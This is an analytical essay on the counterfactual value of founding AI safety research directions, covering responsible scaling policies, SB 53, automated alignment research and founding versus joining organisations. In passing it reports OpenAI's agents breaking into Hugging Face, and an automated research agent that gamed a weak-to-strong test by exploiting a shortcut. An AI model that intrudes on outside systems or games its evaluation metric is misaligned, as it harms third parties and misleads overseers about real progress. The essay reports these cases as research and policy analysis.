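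The wording is a better test. METR had asked which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The law also covers outside assessment, security for the model's weights, and updates to the framework, which were all standard parts of company policies by then.

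The law doesn't require a developer to pause if its safeguards fall short. The developer must explain how it reviews risks before release, but no official sets the thresholds. The law mostly holds the company to its own framework. If the company doesn't follow the framework it publishes, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

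Industry opposition explains much of this. According to the committee, the bill's supporters responded to opponents' objections by dropping the independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and lowering the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In its simplest form, the claim about New York fails a hoop test, because the state's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 contained any safety protocols. MultiState was already comparing the two bills that July. California's influence came later, when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53 before she signed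 it in December. *Trust but Verify* also traces the Californian approach to the working group's report, of which Singer was a lead author. Cuéllar, another contributor, has since joined Anthropic. The account therefore comes from people describing the influence of their own work, though that doesn't make it wrong.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. California had removed this requirement, which would have begun there in 2030. So a law can copy another law's structure and still be much stricter.

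### Changes to company policies in 2025 and 2026

Capability thresholds began to require extra work from companies in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its policy then required stronger safeguards (ASL-3), and the company deployed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop these. That is believable, because it had publicly described the planned classifiers in October 2024, months before any model needed them. But Anthropic also narrowed the security requirement shortly before it took effect. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that, after a revision on 14 May, ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had excluded only those working for a state.

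In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework that September to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control.

The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic released the third version of its policy. Until then, Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company dropped this commitment and moved some of its most demanding standards, such as security against theft by foreign states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's main reason was that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful ones. It also admitted that thresholds were much more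 ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which raised concern but didn't prove that the models were dangerous.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and to publish a list of non-binding safety goals. It kept the safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

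The blogger thezvi, however, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier policy was clearly presented as unconditional. This is nearly true of the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. METR's original proposal had also allowed a developer to continue if its rivals' progress was dangerous enough, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

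Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked for help with the original framing, led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, which weakened the idea's most demanding element. His share of the impact therefore has to include both his contribution to the idea and his large part in weakening that element.

OpenAI supplied the strongest evidence of substantive adoption six months later. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, because it was skilled at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, at which a model needs safeguards even during development. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules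 after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring raised computing costs by roughly a fifth.

This ranks above anything known about interpretability, because a company visibly changed its behavior. But a month earlier OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and a company might well pause after that without any framework. OpenAI treats the break-in and the threshold as separate developments and gives both as reasons. The written threshold probably explains why the company singled out Astra, and perhaps why it acted before the evidence was complete. The break-in explains the scale of the response at least as well as the threshold does.

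On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold and announced stronger safeguards for its release. Astra models have since gone on sale. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

### Whether voluntary thresholds displaced stricter rules

Some critics think the idea did harm because it gave governments an excuse to wait. In October 2023 Simeon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that other dangerous industries already had better methods. Those industries first set an acceptable level of risk, then require the company to show that it stays below it. He thought the policies' reassuring name would help developers carry on without showing this. METR heard similar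 worries from readers, and a month after publication it edited its page to say that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation.

Some evidence suggests that company policies may have displaced stricter law. In 2024 Anthropic, which already had a policy, asked California's legislators to cut back the parts of SB 1047 that the state could enforce before any harm occurred, and to let companies design their own safety plans. SB 53 later took roughly that form. Legislators might have found it harder to let companies set the thresholds if no company had already written any.

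The history of SB 1047 suggests that voluntary company policies did not displace stricter legislation. California's legislature passed this much stricter bill a year after the first company policies, and the bill used safety protocols as its main instrument. If the voluntary policies had displaced it, the governor would probably have cited them as a reason for his veto. In the passages that the legislative committee quotes, he instead objected that the bill covered only the largest models and lacked an empirical basis, and added that "safety protocols must be adopted". Legislators have since asked for further requirements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that in November 2026 California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside developers.

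So displacement looks unlikely, but even a small chance of it can greatly reduce the estimate. Suppose that METR's version brought thresholds forward by nine months and is worth 1 unit a year over a five-year horizon, and that the version that would have replaced it would have been worth 0.7 units a year. By the earlier formula for competing versions, METR's impact is about 2 units. Now suppose there was a 10% chance that, without voluntary policies, governments would have adopted strict rules worth 3 units a year. The expected value of the alternative rises to 0.93 units a year, and METR's impact falls by about half, to 1 unit.

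### How much time METR gained

OpenAI is the earliest plausible replacement for METR. Its framework came three months after Anthropic's, and its researchers had helped to write the May 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI knew about METR's idea when it wrote the framework, so without it OpenAI's version might have taken longer or lacked a level at which development has to stop. The latest plausible replacement is the EU code, which would probably have made developers set thresholds in July 2025, 22 months after the first policy, because the AI Act required large developers to assess serious risks whatever METR did.

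The Seoul summit falls between these dates, and its timing was fixed. If nobody had worked out a usable scheme by May 2024, the companies would probably have signed something like the White House commitments. The next summit, in Paris, focused much more on the economic opportunities of AI, so with a nine-month delay the idea could have missed its best chance of wide agreement. Several groups were already close, so a rediscovery rate of 0.5 to 1 per year from early 2023 seems reasonable. At that rate, the chance that nobody else would have had a scheme ready for Seoul is roughly 30–55%.

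An early start mattered less for the safeguards. Thresholds have no effect until a model approaches one, and Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards 20 months after it published its policy. A policy written a year later would still have been in place by then, though Anthropic would have had less time to build the classifiers.

The best estimate is that companies published policies with capability thresholds six to twelve months earlier than they otherwise would have, though anything from three to 22 months is possible. The gain may be in the lower half of that range because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had work under way, or in the upper half because the White House commitments contained no thresholds and most other signatories published nothing until after Seoul. The American laws probably came less than six months earlier, since their timing depended mainly on Wiener's first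 bill, Newsom's veto and the working group's report. None of the three laws is known to impose a legal duty to stop when safeguards fall short, so there is no gain to count for that duty.

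## How a growing field and automated research change the estimate

Most of the estimates so far of time gained assume a constant rediscovery rate. For directions founded now, the rate is more likely to rise, because the field has many more researchers than it had a few years ago and AI systems have begun to do some of the research. A direction founded today may therefore gain less time than a similar one founded in 2018.

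### When the rate rises

If the rate changes from year to year, the chance that nobody else has started by time t is e^(−R), where R is the sum of the yearly rates up to t. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

Suppose the rate is 0.1 per year for two years and 1.0 for the next three. The first two years add an average of 1.8 years to the time gained. There is an 82% chance that nobody else has started by then, in which case the last three years add another 0.95 years on average. The total is 1.8 + 0.82 × 0.95, or 2.6 years.

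| Rediscovery rate per year | Time gained, T = 5 | Nobody else in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 3.9 years | 61% |
| 0.1 for two years, then 0.3 | 3.4 years | 33% |
| 0.1 for two years, then 1.0 | 2.6 years | 4% |
| 1.0 throughout | 1.0 years | Under 1% |

A jump in the rate to 1.0 after two years reduces the time the founders gained by a third. They also lose nearly all the credit for meeting a deadline in the fifth year, because somebody else would almost certainly have been ready by then. The order of the years matters too. The average rate in this example is 0.64, from which the constant-rate formula would give a gain of only 1.5 years, because it ignores that the low-rate years come first.

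If the jump comes at the start of 2029 and the horizon is the end of 2031, someone who founded a direction at the start of 2018 gains 7.0 years, compared with 2.6 for someone who founds one at the start of 2027. Without the jump, the figures would be 7.5 and 3.9. A founder today gains less than one in 2018 mainly because less time is left, and only partly because more rivals are coming.

### More researchers, often on the same questions

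By one count that removes duplicates, researchers posted 351 AI safety preprints in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, almost eleven times as many. If rediscovery rates had risen in proportion, a direction with a rate of 0.05 in 2021 would have had a rate of about 0.54 in 2025. The time gained by founding it, measured over a five-year period, would have fallen from 4.4 years to 1.7.

The true increase is probably much smaller. McAleese's estimate of full-time technical researchers only doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the number of people who might found a new direction has grown more slowly than the number of papers. The preprint count also relies on search terms for known topics, so it mostly measures growth in existing directions and would miss a paper on a question that has no name yet.

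Newcomers have good reasons to choose known topics, which offer supervisors, job openings and benchmarks on which they can show improvement. Adding a hundred people to interpretability makes it much more likely that two of them will find the same result in the same month, but it may hardly change the chance that somebody starts an unrelated direction.

Larger fields seem to have trouble taking up new ideas. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), a study of about 90 million papers, found that when a field publishes more, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and new papers have more difficulty attracting attention. The effect was clearest in fields far larger than AI safety, so this evidence is only suggestive.

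To see how much clustering could matter, suppose that half of the 2021 preprints explored questions that few others were working on, but only a tenth of the 2025 preprints did. The number of exploratory preprints would then have grown from about 176 to 381. If the rediscovery rate grew in proportion, it would rise from 0.05 to 0.11, and the time gained would be 3.9 years instead of 1.7. Nobody has measured these shares, but classifying a random sample of preprints from each year would give an estimate.

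### How much AI has sped up research

The best outside evidence on automated research covers one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation that included interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

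The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. But Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it.

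The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and his version of their model had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer at under 4%. I take this mainly as a reason to put wide error bars on any rediscovery rate for 2027 and beyond.

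Part of the forecast comes from extrapolating "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work. A founder needs something similar. But capabilities researchers find out quickly whether an idea was good, whereas someone who chooses a new safety question may not find out for years. AI systems may therefore learn to judge capabilities ideas well before they learn to judge new safety questions.

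Faster execution raises output only as far as the slower parts of the work allow. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if half of researchers' time goes into work other than coding, and the two kinds of work can't replace each other, even instant coding at most doubles their output. Another participant in the discussion reports being able to test more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

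The same reasoning applies to a research direction that would otherwise start after ten years on average. If nobody thinks of the question for nine years and making the idea work takes one more, instant execution shortens the wait only to nine years. But if somebody thinks of the question within a year and nobody is available to work on it for the next nine, cheap automated researchers could shorten the wait to about a year, which is the jump from 0.1 to 1.0 in the earlier example.

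Ideas of the second kind seem to be common at AI developers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. If a founder's idea is already among these directions, the founder probably has much less of a head start than the absence of published work suggests.

### Automated researchers in AI safety

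Wen and Qiu's team gave AI agents a safety problem in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model performs no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it performs as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies' best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on programming, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

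The researchers gave each copy of the model a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these, all the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. This convergence is the most useful finding for the rediscovery rate, because if copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, a thousand of them may add little more to the chance of finding a new direction than ten would.

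A larger study in August 2026 gives more evidence that AI can compete with human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents invent training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%.

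This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts on each problem, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. In a second, fairer experiment, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own approach in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so starting from a human idea gave no measurable benefit.

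That result concerns the choice of method for improving a given score, which is much narrower than the choice of what to study. The agents' methods were also conventional. On flattery, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following a paper from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used one well-known family of training methods. When the team accepted only proposals that another model judged novel, the agents produced more unusual ideas, with higher novelty ratings than the human ones. The agents may therefore be easy to make less conventional, provided someone asks them for novel ideas.

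### Two proofs on the same day

Mathematics offers a clearer case of AI systems as rival discoverers. The permanent of a square table of numbers is computed much like the determinant, but with only plus signs. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute it for large tables. This is the VP versus VNP problem, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved his conjecture, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

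OpenAI's proof appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, according to the repository times in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese technology article. No published account settles whether the two were independent. OpenAI can hardly have derived its proof from Anthropic's that quickly, because it also released about 440,000 lines of code for a computer to check. The two proofs also give different bounds. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the number of steps grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for an n-by-n table, while OpenAI has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, but OpenAI's is weaker, and a team that had copied its rival would probably have copied the stronger one.

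The proofs do seem related, though. Aaronson, writing a day later, thought the techniques looked similar. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes some of the ideas as similar and some key steps as different. Both systems could draw on the same published mathematics, and people at each company may have known what the other was attempting. The two proofs were most likely developed independently but from a shared background, as sparse autoencoders were in 2023.

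The time between the announcements is also weak evidence of the time between the discoveries, because a company that already has a proof has a strong reason to publish it as soon as its rival does. OpenAI may have finished days or weeks before or after Anthropic.

Even so, the rate must have risen greatly, because at a constant rate of 0.02 per year, the chance that a second solver appears within a day of the first is about 1 in 18,000. The rivals don't have to be large companies, either. On the day of the two proofs, three academics posted a fast algorithm for another problem that had been open for decades, and said that an OpenAI model had generated all the main ideas.

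These problems were famous, exactly stated, and widely known to matter. They are therefore good evidence about how quickly AI systems can now answer such questions, but much weaker evidence about how soon an AI system would have asked Valiant's question if he hadn't.

### Early work as an input to automated research

Automated research can also make early founders more valuable, because it needs problems to work on. The agents in the August study improved their scores on tests that people had built in the preceding years, including one for deception published in 2025. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no score to improve where nobody has built a test. A founder who defines a problem and builds good tests for it today could direct a large amount of automated work later.

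The value of starting early depends on how long it takes to prepare a direction. Suppose preparation takes a year and produces nothing, and automated research becomes available in two years. It raises the value of a year's work on a prepared direction from 1 unit to 5. Over five years, founders who start now produce 1 unit in the second year and 15 in the last three. If somebody else would have started after two years, they would have spent the third year preparing and produced 10 units in the last two. The founders' impact is 6 units, and 5 of those come from one extra year of automated research.

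If AI systems could do the preparation in a month, the latecomer would produce 14.6 units and the founders' impact would drop to 1.4. The argument for starting early therefore depends on work that AI can't yet do much faster.

Some parts of an early direction are more useful to automated researchers than others. The mathematician Ketan Mulmuley had built a research programme, geometric complexity theory, around a closely related question about permanents and determinants. Neither AI proof used it, according to Aaronson, and both took a more direct route. Both systems answered the question Valiant had posed 47 years earlier, but their proofs did not require the decades of work on Mulmuley's method. Similarly, the agents in the August experiment needed tests from people but gained nothing from the methods people suggested.

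Earlier methods did help in another part of that study. Without their shared survey of the literature, the agents closed 21% of the gap on flattery, down from 29%. This was a single run, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a body of published work can be useful even if no particular idea in it is.

Founders can also misdirect automated research. Methods that did well on several different tests usually generalised, but agents that improved their score on only one test did not find methods that generalised. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. If a founder's test is narrow or easy to cheat on, automated researchers will quickly discover this and may produce hundreds of methods that don't solve the real problem.

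### When founding now still gains time

Founding a new direction now has the most impact when other people haven't yet thought to ask the question. Problems that appear only in the most capable models are good candidates, because few people have seen them and nobody has had time to build tests. Failures that appear only after an AI agent has worked for days are also good candidates, because each trial takes so long that automated researchers can't try hundreds of ideas and lose much of their advantage.

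Founders also keep more of their lead when the preparation depends on other people. Collecting data from real users and persuading several developers to accept the same standard both take months, however many agents are available.

The case is much weaker for a question that already has a clear score, or that a developer has on its list and could hand to agents. For such questions, a rate of 1 per year seems cautious, and it limits the time gained over five years to about one year. A rate of 3 per year limits it to four months. Starting early also gains little if the work needs models that don't exist yet, as Christiano conceded about the follow-up to RLHF.

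If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the useful horizon for many directions may be only about a year. Raising the rediscovery rate from 0.1 to 1.0 per year would then reduce the time gained from 0.95 years to 0.63. A six-month adoption lag would have a larger effect, reducing the time gained to 0.49 years even at the lower rate.

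## Founding an organisation compared with joining one

Someone with a new idea for AI safety research could join an existing organisation instead of founding one, either to work on its current projects or to start the new direction there. Founding an organisation takes staff and money away from other uses, and estimates of the time gained do not include this loss. It can outweigh everything the founder gains by starting early.

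### The three choices in researcher-years

The choices are easier to compare in a common unit. Let a researcher-year be what an average safety researcher at an established organisation produces in a year. The value of founding an organisation is then

chance of success × yearly value × time gained + staff output − displacement

Suppose the new direction has a 20% chance of catching on and, if it does, is worth 20 researcher-years a year to the rest of the field. The time gained is 2.6 years, as in the earlier example in which the rediscovery rate jumps after two years. The direction itself is therefore worth 0.2 × 20 × 2.6, or 10.4 researcher-years on average.

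The founder also hires eight people for three years. New organisations lose time to fundraising, hiring and paperwork, so suppose the staff are only 80% as productive as they would be elsewhere. They produce 8 × 3 × 0.8, or 19.2, researcher-years, while the founder spends all three years on management. If half the staff would otherwise have done safety work, founding displaces 4 × 3, or 12, researcher-years of other safety work. Founding is therefore worth 10.4 + 19.2 − 12, or 17.6, researcher-years.

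The counterfactual impact of joining an organisation is the person's own output, minus what the next candidate would have produced in the same post, plus what that candidate adds elsewhere. Suppose the would-be founder is a very good researcher who would produce 4.5 researcher-years of work in three years. The next candidate would have produced 3.6 in the same post, and adds 1.8 elsewhere. The impact of joining is then 4.5 − 3.6 + 1.8 = 2.7 researcher-years.

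Founding comes out well ahead on these numbers, but they are only assumptions. Suppose instead that other people are about to start the same direction, so founding gains only half a year, and that 90% of the staff have safety jobs available elsewhere. The direction is then worth 2 and the displacement is 21.6, so founding is worth −0.4, which is worse than joining. Either change alone would leave founding ahead, at 9.2 for the first and 8 for the second.

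In the first version, founding would have more impact than joining even if the direction never caught on, because the staff alone contribute 7.2 researcher-years after displacement. So a founder can have a large impact without an original idea if the organisation employs people who would otherwise have left the field. New directions are much rarer than new organisations, so a 20% chance of starting a successful direction is optimistic. At a 4% chance, founding is worth 9.3 researcher-years.

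A short horizon changes the result more. If only the next year matters, and the staff are 40% productive because they spend most of it getting started, they produce 3.2 researcher-years and displace 4. The direction is unlikely to reach users in time, so founding is worth about −0.8 researcher-years. A year in an existing job is worth 0.9, or a little less if the new employee needs time to settle in too.

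### Starting the direction inside an existing organisation

An employee who starts a new direction keeps the value of joining (2.7 researcher-years) and, if the employer agrees, adds the value of the direction (10.4 researcher-years). With a 50% chance of agreement, the expected total is 0.5 × 10.4 + 2.7, or 7.9 researcher-years. Colleagues who help would mostly have done other safety work at the same organisation, so the work they give up roughly offsets what they contribute.

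| Choice | First set of assumptions | Little time gained, and 90% of staff have other safety jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Found an organisation | 17.6 | −0.4 |
| Join one | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Start the direction inside one | 7.9 | 3.7 |

Starting inside comes second on the favourable assumptions and first on the unfavourable ones, so it is the safest of the three options for somebody who can't tell how much displacement to expect. If the employer were certain to agree, starting inside would be worth 13.1 on the favourable assumptions. Founding would still lead by 4.5, but entirely because of the extra staff, not the idea.

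If the employer is an AI developer, starting inside may also shorten the adoption lag. With a constant rediscovery rate of 0.1 and a five-year horizon, cutting the lag from two years to one raises the time gained from 2.6 years to 3.3. The employee's total rises to 15.9 if the employer is certain to agree. Employees can also study the largest models directly, which matters because many behaviours that worry safety researchers do not appear in small models. An outsider may also spend months finding something a developer already knows but has not published.

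The weakness of joining an organisation is that researchers need its permission to pursue a new direction. OpenAI and DeepMind let their staff develop learning from human feedback, but before a line of work has produced results, a manager may decide whether it continues based on personal taste. A company can also promise support and then withhold it, as OpenAI did with computing resources for its safety team. Some directions, such as independent audits of a developer, are unsuitable for that developer to pursue.

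A person with an idea can sometimes find out what an employer would allow by asking before accepting the job. A clear written agreement to spend two years on the new direction, unlike a friendly remark in an interview, would make starting inside an existing organisation much more attractive than it is at the even odds above.

### Who fills the jobs that the staff leave

The comparison so far is unfair to founding in one respect. It counts the useful work the next candidate does elsewhere if the would-be founder takes a job. But if the founder hires someone from another safety group, it treats that person's old job as empty for three years, although the employer would normally hire a replacement.

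In the joining example, having the person in the job added 2.7 of the 4.5 researcher-years they produced, or 60%. If the staff's old employers likewise lose only 60% of what the staff would have produced there, displacement in the unfavourable case falls from 21.6 to 13 researcher-years. Founding is then worth 8.2 researcher-years instead of −0.4, more than either alternative.

If there are no suitable replacements, the full 21.6 is right. But then nobody would have filled the would-be founder's job either, so joining is worth the whole 4.5, and founding comes out almost 5 researcher-years worse than joining.

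The comparison between founding and joining depends heavily on whether capable people are waiting for safety jobs. If they are, a new organisation adds jobs to the field even when it hires from other safety organisations, because someone else fills each vacancy. If they aren't, the new organisation mostly moves people around and makes them less productive for a while. Anyone who assumes plenty of spare talent when valuing a new organisation should assume the same when valuing an ordinary job.

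### What the money would have done

Founding an organisation also takes money, which for nine people at $200,000 each per year, including computing and office costs, comes to $5.4 million over three years. Joining one costs funders almost nothing extra, because the employer would have paid the next candidate a similar salary.

Suppose a funder's next-best grant would have bought one extra researcher-year, after displacement, for every $1 million. The founder's organisation then displaces another 5.4 researcher-years, and its value falls from 17.6 to 12.2. Founding would do no better than joining if the funder could buy an extra researcher-year elsewhere for about $360,000. That price is plausible, so a funder with excellent alternatives could reasonably turn down an organisation that looks good on its own.

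Good alternatives may lack funding because no one has had time to assess their proposals. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its headcount within about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Its staff thought the impact per dollar stayed about the same. Although they were judging their own grants, this is some evidence that in 2024 the team was short of people to assess proposals rather than short of good proposals. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide evaluate AI safety grants. A founder whose application takes weeks of their time may prevent another group from getting a grant, even when there is plenty of money for both.

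Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make money much less scarce. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts at a total of about $144 billion, based on the share price of 23 November. That total excludes the cofounders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price but is not legally binding.

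A founder can't count on any of this money yet. According to Canelakes, most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days and the cofounders for up to a year, and the company has announced no timetable for spending from its fund. Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety, or sit for years in donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement. New funding has also disappeared before. In 2022 a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX suddenly made far more money available for AI safety, and people left their jobs to start organisations. The exchange collapsed within months, and they had to compete for the remaining funding.

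Private investors are another source of funding. If they would otherwise have backed an unrelated software company, their money displaces hardly any safety work. But they expect a product, and a plan that appeals to them may drift from the original safety problem, which may lower the chance of success in the formula.

### Capable people without safety jobs

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn made the best-known argument that the field does have spare talent. He had just founded the evaluation group Apollo Research and acknowledged that this biased him. He also thought that it is normally smarter to join an existing organisation, learn from its senior people and help it grow.

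In his view circumstances were not normal, because the existing organisations were rejecting far too many good candidates. He thought one could start a handful of organisations from the applicants in Apollo's current hiring round alone. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The low figure includes those who could contribute within a month, and the high figure adds those who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He said he had no solid method behind these numbers.

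If Hobbhahn was right, displacement is small. Many of the people a new organisation hires would otherwise have worked at ordinary technology companies, and some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. In the extreme case that none of the eight would have done safety work, founding is worth 29.6 researcher-years in the first example. Hobbhahn added that a failed organisation does little harm, since its staff will have learned useful skills and can apply for jobs elsewhere.

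Newer figures partly support him. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Research fellowships across the field expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, several times the roughly 600 people doing technical safety research full time the year before. Existing organisations can't hire most of them at their current rate of growth.

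But the number of rejected applications can overstate how many researchers are available, since someone who applies to six programmes and gets into one counts as five rejections. MATS reports that about 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of a founder's hires would have done so anyway, the displacement is 19.2 researcher-years, which equals what the staff produce in the example. Only the value of the direction itself could then justify the organisation.

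By 2026 many organisations were no longer short of promising juniors but struggled to find people who could supervise them, and AI systems were taking over some of the work that juniors used to do. A new organisation needs senior people at least as much as an old one. If it hires one away from another group, several juniors there may lose their mentor, and a staff count would not include this loss. Without any senior hires, 80% productivity is optimistic, and at 50% the staff in the first example would produce only as much as they displaced.

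### Expanding the organisations that already exist

One reply to Hobbhahn is that anyone capable of founding an organisation could probably be a senior manager in an existing one, and might do more good there. Companies tend to grow by a similar percentage whatever their size, so a large one usually adds more people than a small one. Someone who helps a large safety team grow slightly faster could therefore create as many jobs as a founder, without the administrative work of setting up an organisation.

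Hobbhahn answered that existing safety groups were hiring so slowly that a founder could build a team faster, and that someone with a different agenda might not be able to use their management skills in an existing group. A commenter added that many people live in places with no safety organisation and cannot move.

The figures in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* make his first answer plausible. An organisation growing 25% a year needs 32 people before it adds eight in a year, and only three of the seventy entries in the paper's technical table are that large. Groups founded since the start of 2023 employed 243 (39%) of the 620 people at active organisations. Those 243 people equal about three quarters of the increase from the earlier estimate of 300 people in 2022.

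This overstates what new organisations added. Many of those 243 people would have found safety jobs elsewhere, and some just moved, as METR's staff did when it separated from its parent organisation. The table also lists only 40 people at Anthropic, which is almost certainly too few. If Anthropic's safety teams grew by a few hundred in those years, existing organisations accounted for much more of the growth than the table shows.

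After talking to people at several safety groups, Magdalena Wache concluded that growing an existing organisation is much harder than it looks. Large organisations take more effort to manage and are slower to change direction, and extra staff don't necessarily reduce the overhead per person. Projects in the same organisation also share a reputation, so one team's mistake can damage the others. Wache had previously thought that new organisations were mostly a waste, because existing ones already had managers and operations staff, and more people in one place could collaborate more easily.

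This is partly because the number of pairs of people who might need to talk to each other grows faster than the number of people. Nine people form 36 pairs, but adding nine people to an organisation of fifty creates another 486. Most of those pairs would never need to talk, and a sensible manager would make the nine a separate team. But a team with its own budget and the freedom to set its own direction is already nearly a separate organisation.

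Separate organisations have their own overhead, which is why the example assumes 80% productivity. Hobbhahn had feared that Apollo would struggle to find people to run its finances, hiring and offices, but he found many good candidates. By 2026, though, experienced operations staff were among the hardest people to hire in AI safety. This shortage weakens the case for having many small organisations, because each needs at least one such person, although several can share an outside provider for accounts and legal work.

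### How much of the field works at Anthropic

Anthropic is the obvious place to join, but estimates of its share of the field vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 40 people there, about 6% of the people it counts in technical AI safety. Informal tallies that give more weight to the most skilled people put Anthropic's share above half. One of these, limited to people in effective altruism (the movement from which much of the field grew), came to about 55%.

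Neither figure is reliable. The low one seems to leave out most of the company's safety staff, and the high one depends on who does the weighting. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the people working on safety at the AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. The table lists only 90 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together, so it probably misses many of them, but there may still be few enough that a single good hire matters.

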